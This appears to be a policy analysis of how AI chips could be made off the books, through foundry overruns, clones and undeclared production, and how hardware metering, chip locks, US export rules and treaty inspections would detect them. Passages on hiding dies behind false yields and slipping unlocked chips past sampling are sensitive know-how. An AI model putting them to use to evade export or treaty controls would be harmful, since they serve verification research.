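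A government could also rely on a company that runs its own factories. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates several new Chinese fabs, and they say it has bought more than $9 billion worth of equipment. They cite reports that these plants could make more than SMIC in 2026. If Huawei makes its chips in its own plants, it has no outside customer to check the yield and no contract to exceed. Any chips it hides would be authorized but undeclared, so they would not be overproduced in the engineers' sense.

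The same arithmetic applies to SMIC, but an inspector would be in a worse position there because SMIC's yields are not public. Patel and colleagues describe them as poor for its 7-nanometre processes, especially for dies as large as the Ascend's. They assume SMIC might use up to 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies. At that volume, and with CSIS's estimate of about 80 dies per wafer, one percentage point of yield would be 16,000 dies a month. A plant whose yield is low and still improving could report last month's yield again and keep the extra working dies.

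The commercial argument is convincing for a foundry like TSMC, which has many powerful customers and little to gain, but not for a plant controlled by a government that joined a treaty reluctantly. That government would still need memory and packaging, and it would need to have the plant already, since nobody can secretly build a factory for leading AI chips today.

### How many clones could go uncounted

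A foundry that overproduces a genuine chip hides a small share of a known run, but a run of clones is missing entirely from the design owner's records. If a cloner ordered 10,000 wafers with the same yield as before, all 378,000 good dies would go unrecorded there. Whether clones are a serious problem therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can make them.

A stolen layout is hard to use at any foundry other than the one it was designed for. Each foundry gives its customers rules for the width and spacing of every shape, along with a library of small ready-made circuits, and engineers build the layout from these. Another foundry has different rules, and its transistors behave differently, so it can't simply print the same file. A thief who has only the layout would in practice have to order the chips from the original foundry, on the original process. The staff there might recognize the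 design, but TSMC's experience with Huawei's dies suggests that this isn't a reliable safeguard.

To use a different factory, the cloner has to redesign the chip. This is easier with the original design code, because software can generate a new layout from it for the new factory's process. Engineers still have to redesign some circuits by hand, such as those that send signals to memory or other chips. The cloner also needs new masks, a new test program and usually several rounds of corrections.

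A cloner using a less advanced factory would also have trouble fitting the H100 on one die. TSMC makes the chip on a 4-nanometre-class process, and the same circuits would take up more space on an older one. The die is already 814 mm² and the maximum die size is 858 mm², so it could grow by only about 5%. The cloner would have to leave out some of the cores or divide the processor between several dies, and much of the work would then be new design.

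Moving a large AI chip between factories is possible. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's Ascend dies came from both TSMC and SMIC. But SMIC struggled to start production even though Huawei owned the design, employed its designers and was moving between two 7-nanometre-class processes. A thief with an unfamiliar design and no help from its designers should expect a slower start and lower yields.

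The cloner could instead reverse-engineer a chip, which only requires buying one. Engineers remove the layers one at a time, photograph each under an electron microscope and use software to work out how the transistors connect. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so even if the software misread only one in a billion, about 80 errors would remain. An AI chip contains many copies of the same cores, which reduces the work because the engineers need to decode only one copy of each. But an error in that copy would appear in every core made from it, so switching off a few faulty cores would no longer save the chip.

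Reverse engineering also produces a circuit without its designers' explanations, such as which signals must arrive first and how to test each block. The cloner then has to fit the circuit to a new process, as a thief would. Someone with the skills to do all this might do better to study the original for ideas and design a new chip. That chip would be a competitor's product rather than a clone, and a registry would need to include it for different reasons.

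Clones of leading AI chips are probably much rarer than overproduced chips could be, although a state that succeeded even once could make many. A cloner would most plausibly start from stolen code, which avoids the need to reverse-engineer the chip and doesn't tie the cloner to one factory.

News reports about stolen chip secrets often don't involve overproduced or cloned dies. In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former deputy manager at TSMC for allegedly copying 21 documents about technologies that Taiwan protects as nationally important. According to *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026), they allege that he worked with a Hong Kong national in 2023 and 2024 to set up CSMAC, a company in China that would analyse semiconductor materials. They are seeking seven years in prison under the National Security Act and the Trade Secrets Act. TSMC discovered the copying through an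 internal investigation and recovered all the documents. Prosecutors did not charge the Hong Kong suspect because he has died.

Accounts of the case differ on the number of defendants. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026) mentions one, while Chen's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted four former employees. James's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026) adds that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network with links to the Chinese military.

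None of these accounts mentions a customer's chip design among the documents. The allegedly stolen secrets were the foundry's own. Another factory could use them to improve its materials or yield, but could not learn from them how to make an Nvidia processor. Such thefts could eventually give a cloner a better factory, but they don't themselves add any chips to the world's stock. A chip that a Chinese company designed itself and made with stolen process knowledge would not be a clone.

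## Engineering research: designs that let the owner count or lock each chip

An inspector who checks wafers, masks and yields has to rely on the foundry's records. Since 2001, engineers have worked on another approach, hardware metering, which gives each chip an identity that the foundry can't choose or a lock that it can't open. Much of this research targets overproduced and cloned chips. Koushanfar's survey uses the term "unregistered ICs", though it means integrated circuits missing from the designer's own database.

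### An honest designer and a foundry that may cheat

*Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2007) explains the problem using two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice owns a design and pays Bob, who runs a foundry, to make a certain number of chips. Bob has the masks, so extra chips cost him very little, and Alice can't see how many he makes.

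*Hardware Metering* (Koushanfar and Qu, 2001), the first paper on the subject, describes a hypothetical start-up that hires a foundry to make 10 million copies of its chip. The first 2 million sell out almost at once. Sales then slow down, even after a price cut, and a market survey finds about 12 million similar products in use. The start-up suspects the foundry of making extra chips, but all the chips are identical, so it can't show that any particular one is illegal.

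Alkabani and Koushanfar think the most likely attackers are rich foundries and foreign governments, so the designer's opponent can be very powerful. They consider governments that steal from the designer, but not governments that work with the designer or give it orders.

### Checking chips against a list

Passive metering gives each chip an identity but doesn't stop any chip from working. The designer keeps a list of the chips it approved and checks chips found on the market against that list. An identity that isn't on the list or turns up twice points to an extra chip.

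A serial number is of little use here, because a foundry can write the same number on two chips. Serial numbers have also raised privacy concerns. According to Koushanfar's survey, Intel gave its Pentium III processors a number that software could read, and some websites could read it even after the owner had disabled it. Privacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in 1999, and Intel left the number out of its next generation of processors.

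The silicon itself can provide a better identity. Transistors vary slightly at random, even between chips made from the same masks, and a small circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF) can turn these differences into a string of bits. The foundry can read the bits but can't choose them or reproduce them on another chip. Heat, voltage changes and ageing can alter a few of the bits, so the designer has to add error correction.

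Koushanfar and Qu instead proposed varying how each chip works inside. They left a small part of the control logic programmable, so each chip could have its own internal arrangement and still give the same results as the others. They tested the idea in software on standard designs. Even the smallest, with 15 registers (small stores for intermediate values), allowed more than 1.3 trillion versions. None of the versions needed extra registers, and control logic often takes up less than 1% of a chip. But the programmable part can require extra manufacturing steps, which would add to the cost.

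Passive metering can reveal overproduced and cloned chips, but how well it works depends on how many chips the designer can check. If a fraction *f* of the chips in circulation is unlisted and the designer checks *k* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one unlisted chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Share of chips unlisted | 10 chips checked | 100 chips checked | 1,000 chips checked |
|---|---|---|---|
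| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Suppose a designer orders 10,000 chips, and the foundry makes 10,500 and sells the extra 500 itself. About 4.8% of the chips in circulation are then unlisted. Checking 48 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one unlisted chip, and a sample of that size would contain two or three on average.

This assumes that the extra chips are among those the designer might check. If all 500 went to a closed government facility, the designer could check every chip on the market and find nothing wrong. Even if all 500 were for sale, a single dealer might have them, and checking 48 chips from other dealers would not reveal the surplus. Passive metering is therefore much better at catching a foundry that sells its surplus than one that gives it to a government.

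The designer also needs a larger sample if the foundry copies valid identities, because a copy looks genuine until the designer finds another chip with the same identity. Koushanfar and Qu calculate the chances when a foundry makes two chips with each of 1,000 valid identities. A designer who tests 50 chips has a 46.64% chance of finding a matching pair, and one who tests 100 has a 92.62% chance. If the extra 1,000 chips had unlisted identities instead, testing seven chips would give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

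The difference is greater in a large production run with a small surplus. If a foundry copied 10,000 identities from a run of a million chips, the designer would have to test about 15,000 chips for a 90% chance of finding two with the same identity. If the surplus chips had unlisted identities instead, testing about 230 would give the same chance of finding one. An identity that the foundry can't copy is therefore worth some extra engineering.

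### Chips that need a key

Active metering doesn't depend on finding the extra chips, because no chip works until the designer supplies a key. Alkabani and Koushanfar built their version, the first of its kind, around the finite state machine, the part of a chip that moves it from one step of its work to the next. It works as follows:

1. The designer adds many extra states to the machine, and the chip can't do its job in any of them.
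2. The foundry makes the chips. When a chip is switched on, the random variation in its silicon puts it in one of the extra states.
3. The foundry reads the state and sends it to the designer.
4. The designer, who has the only map of the states, works out a series of inputs that leads from there to the normal starting state.
5. The foundry enters these inputs, which serve as the key, and the chip starts to work.

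Alkabani and Koushanfar tried this in design software on a standard set of test circuits. They didn't make any chips, partly because they were quoted $500,000 for a 65-nanometre chip. With the larger of two locks, the biggest circuit grew from 32,246 to 32,502 units of area, or 0.8%. It used 1.3% more power and was no slower. The smallest circuit became about 15 times as large, because the lock takes up roughly the same space in any circuit.

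In simulations, the larger lock withstood more than half a million random guesses on average. When the design included a "black hole", a group of states that the chip can't leave, the simulated attacker never unlocked the chip within the limit of a million guesses.

Alkabani and Koushanfar acknowledge that the test circuits, which dated from 1989, were far simpler than the chips of 2007. They expected a lock for an industrial chip to add less than 1% to its area. That seems plausible for an AI processor too, but the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to add such a lock to a chip with 80 billion transistors.

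A related method, logic locking, adds gates throughout the circuit that corrupt its signals unless they receive the right key. According to *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026), the designer usually sends the foundry a locked layout without the key, the foundry makes and delivers the chips, and the key is then stored in tamper-proof memory on each one. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) reports that published attacks have broken or weakened many locking schemes.

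Even a perfect lock might not stop overproduction. According to the University of Florida slides, several key-based schemes are effective against clones but not against overproduced or defective chips, because a foundry can claim a low yield and ask for more keys. In many of these schemes, the foundry must unlock a die before testing it, so the run of 10,000 wafers in the earlier yield example would need 630,000 keys, including keys for the faulty dies. The designer would notice if the foundry asked for another 10,000 keys to cover secret wafers, but not if it unlocked 6,300 good dies and reported them as failures.

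A lock also stops someone who clones the chip by copying the locked layout, but a thief with a version of the design code from before the lock was added could build the chip without it.

### Letting the designer decide which chips pass

The secure split test deals with false yields by taking the decision about which chips pass away from the foundry. In the original version, the foundry had to send the designer a number from each die and wait for a test key before it could test that die. That would mean 630,000 separate waits in the example above. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, proposed a faster version in which the foundry sends its results in one batch:

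1. Each die generates a secret random number, which locks the die and scrambles its test results. The die also encrypts the number so that only the designer can read it.
2. The foundry tests the dies and sends the designer their identities, the encrypted numbers and the scrambled results.
3. The designer decrypts the numbers, calculates what a good die would have produced in each case, and tells the foundry which dies passed.
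4. The packager assembles those dies and tests them again. The designer first sends it a new random number that changes the scrambling, so the packager can't simply resend the foundry's results.
5. The designer checks the new results and sends a separate key for each chip that passed.

A foundry could still make a good die look faulty, but it would gain nothing because the die would stay locked. The same is true of a packager that lies about the final test. If a packager unlocked a chip and then reported it broken, the designer would still have the chip's identity on file and could recognize it later.

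Rahman and colleagues report that, with suitable settings, about half the output bits differ from the correct ones. Half is ideal, because an output with every bit wrong would be easy to correct. The method requires extra circuits for the random numbers, the locks and the scrambling. Designers can save space by scrambling the results after the chip compresses them. Rahman and colleagues estimate that tenfold compression would make the main scrambling block a hundred times smaller.

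The split test covers more types of counterfeit than an ordinary lock does. According to the University of Florida slides, it is effective against overproduced, cloned and defective chips, and a few added sensors would let the designer catch out-of-specification ones as well. For an AI processor, the designer would also have to decide how many faulty cores to accept and make sure the test results showed them.

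### Splitting the layout between two factories

Unlike all these schemes, split manufacturing hides part of the layout from the foundry. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest layers of wiring, and a second factory, which the designer trusts, adds the rest of the wiring on top. The upper layers are easier to make, so the second factory can be less advanced. The first foundry can still make extra wafers, but the chips on them won't work without the upper wiring.

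Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford suggested split manufacturing to DARPA, the US military's research agency, in about 2006. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) says that it addresses overproduced, cloned and tampered chips. The survey treats these as problems of design and manufacture, and the other four types of counterfeit as problems of the market for parts. This fits the claim that overproduced and cloned chips belong together, though the survey groups chips by where the cheating happens and so puts tampered chips with them.

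Split manufacturing has also been used to make working chips. Perez and Pagliarini cite projects that produced chips with almost no faults and about 5% lower performance. However, they add that findings vary widely on how much of the hidden wiring the first foundry could work out.

Split manufacturing also protects against fewer parties than logic locking does. In a comparison by Knechtel and Patnaik (2019), logic locking protects a design from both foundries, the test site and the end user, while basic split manufacturing protects it only from the first foundry. The owner has to trust the second foundry, which sees the finished chip. But the second foundry can complete only the wafers it receives, so an inspector could compare the two companies' wafer counts, which should match. This check is useful only if the companies don't collude.

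An AI chip would be hard to split between two factories. The second factory's wiring has to line up with the first factory's and obey both factories' design rules. Memory blocks typically use four or five layers of metal, so the designer would have to redraw them if the split came below those layers. Two foundries would also have to agree to finish each other's wafers, whereas TSMC now both makes and packages many AI chips.

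### What the industry has adopted

Chip identities are common in industry, but the more elaborate methods are much rarer. Guin and colleagues wrote in 2014 that many techniques for avoiding counterfeits were not used in production and needed more research. Perez and Pagliarini found in 2020 that split manufacturing was not part of the ordinary supply chain. Balla, Zhao and Koushanfar are more positive in *ICtoken* (2024). They say that some prevention techniques have been used commercially and describe PUFs as tried and tested, but they don't say how many companies lock their chips against the foundry.

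The low uptake is understandable, because a lock takes engineering time and can delay testing, and a mistake in it could disable good chips. The designer would take on this work and risk to prevent a kind of cheating that has very few publicly documented cases.

Balla and colleagues also propose a public ledger that would come close to a chip registry. Each chip would have a digital token recording its identity, owner and stage in the supply chain, and the token could carry an encrypted copy of the key that unlocks the chip. A token takes 714 bytes, so tokens for all of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would need only about 14 gigabytes. But a chip gets a token only when somebody enrols it, and a company that wanted to hide chips would leave them out.

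### Device keys and off-switches for AI chips

AI chips already have something like passive metering, since Nvidia's records of the keys in its data-centre processors can serve as the list of registered chips. Koushanfar warns in a survey that a foundry can reproduce an identity burned into fuses, though an ordinary counterfeiter may not be able to. Copying the key is much harder if the factory never sees it, for example because it reaches the chip in encrypted form.

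In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe "offline licensing", in which an AI chip performs operations only if it has a valid licence. They present it as an option for governments if the risks from AI come to justify it, and say it still needs better protection against tampering, which states might attempt.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes countering tampering by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the die. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner, and the authorizer signs a licence for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance, which runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches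 zero, the operation stops. The allowance also starts at zero each time the chip powers on.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Because this estimate is calculated from the sizes of published circuits, it doesn't show how the blocks would affect a real chip's speed or how hard they would be to lay out.

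This design would suit a treaty better than the older locks for two reasons. First, the public key for checking licences would be in the mask pattern, so every die printed with those masks would have the lock, including dies from secret wafers. Second, the licences would expire. An ordinary lock is opened once, and the chip can then be moved to a closed facility, where no market sample would find it. A chip with Petrie's blocks would stop working there unless its owner kept requesting new licences. If a company declared 90,000 chips but requested enough licences for 100,000, the authorizer would have reason to ask why, though restarts would account for some of the extra requests.

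The proposal covers only future chips. New hardware usually takes years to design and even longer to replace installed hardware, and the leading chip designers would have to cooperate. Petrie's main concern is a secret non-state project to unlock 10,000 or more chips, with a budget of perhaps $1 billion. Petrie treats a state that has the chips and attacks them openly as a more ambitious threat, and notes that such a state might also have helped design or make them.

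### Who would hold the keys

In the older schemes, the designer always holds the keys. Alkabani and Koushanfar promise that nobody can use a chip without the designer's "explicit consent". That protects Alice from Bob, but it does nothing about authorized, undeclared production, because Alice wants those chips and will unlock them.

A company that had 100,000 AI chips made and declared 90,000 would issue keys for all 100,000. If a regulator had only the declared list, a random sample of 22 from all the chips would have a 90% chance of including at least one of the 10,000 undeclared chips. But the company decides which rooms the inspectors see, and it would be unlikely to put the undeclared chips in those rooms.

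The split test could make a regulator's job harder. In ordinary production, the foundry has its own record of which dies work, and an inspector can compare it with the designer's. Under the split test, the foundry sees only scrambled results and relies on the designer to say which dies passed. A dishonest designer could report some good dies as failures, have them packaged elsewhere and unlock them later. The foundry's records would list those dies as scrap, and the foundry might not know they were good.

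Somebody else would therefore have to hold at least some of the keys. The metering literature has two ideas that a regulator could borrow. First, Alkabani and Koushanfar suggest that each company that licenses a circuit block to the designer could put its own lock in the block. The designer couldn't run the finished chip without that company's key, so the company could collect royalties on every chip. A treaty body could supply a block on similar terms.

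Koushanfar's survey describes the other idea, a certificate authority that acts as an intermediary between the suppliers, the designer and the foundry. The authority receives the design before manufacture and each chip's identity afterwards, and collects the unlocking keys from the companies. This arrangement was meant to settle questions of trust between businesses, but it would also let an outside body count the chips before they started working.

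Petrie suggests that domestic regulators or the countries in an international agreement could authorize AI chips, but doesn't settle who should. The choice determines which kinds of cheating the lock could stop. The table assumes that the lock works and that every chip has one.

| Who holds the keys | Would it stop a foundry that overproduces? | Would it stop a designer that hides chips? | Would it stop a government that directs both? |
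|---|---|---|---|
| The designer | Yes | No | No |
| The designer's national regulator | Yes | Yes, if the regulator is independent | No |
| Several rival countries, which must all agree | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Joint control of the keys is the strongest arrangement in theory and probably the hardest to negotiate. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys, mainly to protect against theft. If those parties were rival governments, each could shut down the others' data centres by refusing to sign. Longer licences would reduce this threat, but a hidden chip could then run for longer before it needed a new licence. Few governments would accept such a veto over their most important computers unless they were very worried about what others might do with theirs.

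The table's assumption that every chip has a lock is also a large one, because the designer draws the layout and could order a second version without the security blocks to get undeclared chips. To counter tampering in design or manufacture, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of chips and photographing their circuits.

If 1% of the chips lacked working blocks, inspectors would have to take apart about 230 for a 90% chance of finding one. At $23,000 each, the price in the Houston smuggling case, the destroyed chips would be worth about $5.3 million, which a treaty body could probably afford. But sampling has the same weakness here as in passive metering. If the unlocked version were made with its own set of masks and went straight to a secret site, inspectors would never have one to take apart. They would have a better chance of finding it at the foundry,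 which would need a second set of masks and wafers to use them on.

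## What rules and treaty proposals ask of foundries and packagers

American regulators have so far relied on paperwork. Since January 2025, a foundry or packager that wants to ship an advanced chip has had to show who designed it or how many transistors it has. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 made this harder for designers in China and some other countries. Treaty proposals would also put monitors in factories. The American rules are suited to cases like Huawei's, which prompted them, but they would probably fail to detect a foundry that made more chips than it reported.

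### The foundry rule of January 2025

Under guidance from 2023, foundries were to treat a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign, whatever the customer said about its performance. The Commerce Department's export control agency later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could order a die just below the threshold and hire a packager to build it into something more powerful. Foundries had trouble checking a chip's performance because a contract could forbid them to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file anyway.

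The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, reversed the burden of proof. It covers logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, and any logic chip whose transistors are not flat. When a foundry or packager exports or transfers such a chip, the agency presumes that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The company then needs a licence for any destination in the world, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

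1. The chip's designer is on the agency's list of approved designers or qualifies as an "authorized" one.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packager does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

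A real AI chip is still controlled even if the presumption is overcome. Nvidia is an approved designer, but nobody may send an H100 to China without a licence. Approval lets the foundry rely on what Nvidia tells it about the chip.

The foundry calculates the transistor count itself instead of relying on the customer. It multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the dies in the package. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a package reaches 30 billion with 300 mm² of silicon. Splitting a large processor into several small dies doesn't lower the count if they all end up in the same package.

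This method would have exposed Huawei's dies. About 80 of them fit on a wafer, which implies an area of about 670 mm². A die that size has fewer than 30 billion transistors only if the process fits fewer than 45 million into a square millimetre, and TSMC's 7-nanometre processes fit considerably more. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorized designer, and the packaging apparently took place in China. To follow the rule, TSMC would therefore have needed a licence for the order.

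### Approved and authorized companies

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. The list of approved packagers had 24, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE. A committee of several US agencies decides which companies to add, considering each company's record on export controls, its ownership and relationships, and its ability to prevent diversion. The committee may also ask to visit a company's site. A company must have already designed or packaged chips, or have credible plans to do so. Companies with a parent in Macau or an embargoed country are ineligible, because the agency thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

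The requirements are lighter for "authorized" designers, which the agency didn't have to vet first. A designer qualified if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or one of two groups of countries that the United States trusts on export controls, had no parent in Macau or an embargoed country, and agreed to give the foundry certain information. The status was meant to be temporary, and from 13 April 2026 a designer would have it only after applying for full approval, and only for 180 days.

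A week before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. This gave designers more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. The agency expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

The extension also left the rule's weakest point in place for more than eight additional months. A front company in Europe with well-hidden Chinese owners could become authorized by filling in forms, and the transistor limit would not apply to its chips. After December, such a company would have to submit an application for the agency to examine, though 180 days is still long enough to order and receive a batch of wafers.

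### What the quarterly reports leave out

Every three months, foundries must report to the agency on the controlled AI chips they make for authorized designers. Each report gives the designer's name and address, the product names, model numbers if known, and the quantity sold. The first report covered 31 January to 30 April 2025 and was due a month later.

The foundry also submits a vetting form covering whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether any party to the deal is on a US government screening list, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be overpaying. If the foundry can't explain an answer that raises a concern, it has to investigate before going ahead.

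These reports look a little like an early chip registry, but they leave out the most important companies. Foundries don't have to report on approved designers, so the reports don't cover Nvidia's processors or the chips that Alphabet and Amazon design for themselves. An approved designer could order 100,000 AI chips and tell a treaty body about only 90,000, and this rule wouldn't require the foundry to report the order. The agency reserves the right to require reports about approved designers if they raise security concerns.

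The reports also count only what the foundry sold. In the earlier example, a foundry gets 378,000 good dies and admits to 371,700. If the customer is an authorized designer, the foundry truthfully reports selling 371,700. The 6,300 hidden dies would appear only in figures for wafers started, dies tested and dies scrapped, which the agency doesn't ask for.

If the foundry then passed the hidden dies to somebody else, it could well need a licence for the transfer, but a foundry that cheats its customer is unlikely to apply for one. The licence rule could make the punishment heavier, and the records companies must keep could help investigators later if they had a reason to look.

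The rule works somewhat better against clones. Anyone who takes a stolen design to a law-abiding foundry has to pose as its designer, and an unknown company could not get a large AI chip made without a licence, approval or authorized status. But the agency checks the company and not the layout, so an approved designer that had stolen a rival's design would pass.

### The dispute of summer 2026

For over a year it was unclear whether the rule still had any force, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate rule from January 2025 that set worldwide licence requirements and quotas for AI chips. Under the presumption, a foundry must treat a chip as a controlled AI chip, but the requirement to get a licence for such a chip regardless of destination first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule. Without that requirement, a foundry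 could argue that it was free to ship the chip to an unvetted designer outside China.

The House Select Committee on China (2026) raised the problem in a letter of 6 August 2026 from its chairman, John Moolenaar. He believed that TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule, and that many companies already read it as binding. But he feared that some might read it the other way, or use the confusion as a defence if the government prosecuted them. He suggested that the agency either publish guidance confirming the requirement or formally withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers. He also asked for a briefing on whether the agency had found any chips diverted because a foundry had ignored the rule.

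Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that the administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the foundry rule, but Moolenaar's letter applies that announcement only to the AI Diffusion Rule. Moolenaar's account is more convincing because in April 2026 the agency extended a deadline in the foundry rule, which would have been pointless if it had abandoned the rule.

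A similar argument arose over finished chips. On 31 May 2026, the agency confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in enforcement, but Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been one. The guidance didn't settle the question for foundries, so Moolenaar asked for similar guidance for them.

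### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly about Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, but it also changes the foundry rule. It uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order replaced the older term, but the chips are the same.

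The new rule formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule and keeps the presumption, so the agency clearly considers it in force. The rule also gives designers in certain places fewer ways to overcome the presumption. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a South Korean trade-press article, describes this change most clearly. A designer can no longer use the second and third ways, which rely on a transistor count by the foundry or an approved packager, if it or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country in three groups of concern. Designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil can't use them either. All these designers can now overcome the presumption only by being an approved or authorized designer, and Chinese companies are not eligible for either status.

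The change targets a weakness in the transistor limit, which applied to each package but didn't cap the number of packages. A Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Southeast Asia, design a processor with just under 30 billion transistors, and order as many as it could pay for. Several smaller processors are less convenient than one large one, but together they can still do a lot of AI work. In its analysis of the original rule, CSIS had advised Chinese designers to use approved packagers outside China, which was legal at the time.

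It is less clear what happens to an unvetted designer in a country on none of these lists. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the agency kept the worldwide reach of the provision that brings foreign-made AI chips under American law. But the rule withdraws the worldwide licence requirement, and its official summary doesn't mention the separate requirement Moolenaar wanted for foundries. The agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still clarify the point.

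TSMC quickly ordered a halt to affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if the chips don't need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Another source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. TSMC has said publicly only that it knows about the new rules and will comply where they apply, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

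TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on a customer's operating location, parent company, major shareholders, packager and shipping route. These checks extend to orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. Sophgo didn't hide that it was Chinese, so a location check alone would now stop an order like the one in 2023. A false customer that hid its location would also have to hide its owners, packager and shipping route.

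These rules would not affect a hidden overrun, because they rely on TSMC to check its customers without anyone checking TSMC itself. They are also of little use against Chinese foundries such as SMIC, which have no reason to help the United States enforce them.

### Registries and factory inspections

Treaty designs address a different risk, that the company or government reporting the chips is the one hiding them. The simplest design is a global supply registry. Unlike the American reports, the registry proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would include production figures and outside audits, and it would cover every designer, including Nvidia.

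Under a registry, visits to the listed holders could expose a false customer, and the foundry's separate report could expose a designer that declared too few chips. A clone would have an entry under the name of whoever ordered it, and the design's rightful owner might recognize the product if allowed to see the entry. But the registry would be no better than the American reports at detecting an overrun, because the foundry would report the same 371,700 dies to both.

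A chain of custody makes the registry harder to falsify. Each company that handles a chip records its arrival and departure, and inspectors can seal the containers used in transit. If 1,000 dies leave the foundry and the packager receives 990, somebody has to account for the other ten. This would expose theft in transit and make remarking much harder, because a chip would already have an entry before anyone could change its label. To help against overproduction, the chain needs to begin with wafers and include the scrap, because a chain that begins with finished chips would miss dies written off earlier.

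The third design is inspection of the factory itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists this among the methods that need the inspected country's consent, unlike satellite images, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors could check wafers, masks, test records and rejects, which might reveal an overrun. Whistleblowers may matter nearly as much, since many people on the production line would have to cooperate in a large overrun.

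Inspectors would also have to visit packagers, which could hide finished chips by falsely reporting that they failed the final test. Inspecting declared sites can't reveal undeclared ones, and a secret packaging line would be much easier to build than a secret foundry.

### Article VI of the draft agreement

Under Article VI of the 2025 draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, the treaty's technical body would monitor new AI chips from fabrication until they were installed in a declared facility. The monitoring would cover the making of processor dies and high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transfer. If the body found that it could not feasibly monitor a plant, the plant would have to stop making AI chips.

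Article VI also creates a kind of presumption. The American rule requires a foundry to show that a chip is harmless before shipping it without a licence, while Article VI requires a plant to be open to monitoring before it can make the chip at all. This removes one of the easier ways to cheat, in which a government keeps claiming that a plant can't be inspected for technical or security reasons. The plant could not legally make AI chips while it stayed closed to inspectors.

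Including memory is a good choice because it gives monitors a second count to compare with the declared processors. But Article VI doesn't say in detail how to monitor a foundry, and that omission matters most when a foundry reports a false yield. Even under a treaty that adopted the article word for word, monitors could miss the overrun if the technical body counted only wafers and finished chips and didn't test the rejects.

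### Which types each measure would catch

The table assumes that foundries obey the American rules on customers and that treaty inspectors get the access they ask for.

| Measure | False customer | Hidden overrun | Clone | Chips the designer doesn't declare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 | Often, though authorized designers got little vetting | No | Sometimes, if the cloner is an unvetted company | No |
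| US rule of November 2026 | More often, especially for Chinese-owned designers | No | Sometimes, as before | No |
| Registry based on company reports | Yes, if somebody checks the listed holder | No | Perhaps, if the foundry lists the order | Yes, if the foundry reports separately and honestly |
| Chain of custody from the wafer on | Yes, if it continues to the data centre | Partly, if it includes scrap | Yes, at a known foundry | Yes |
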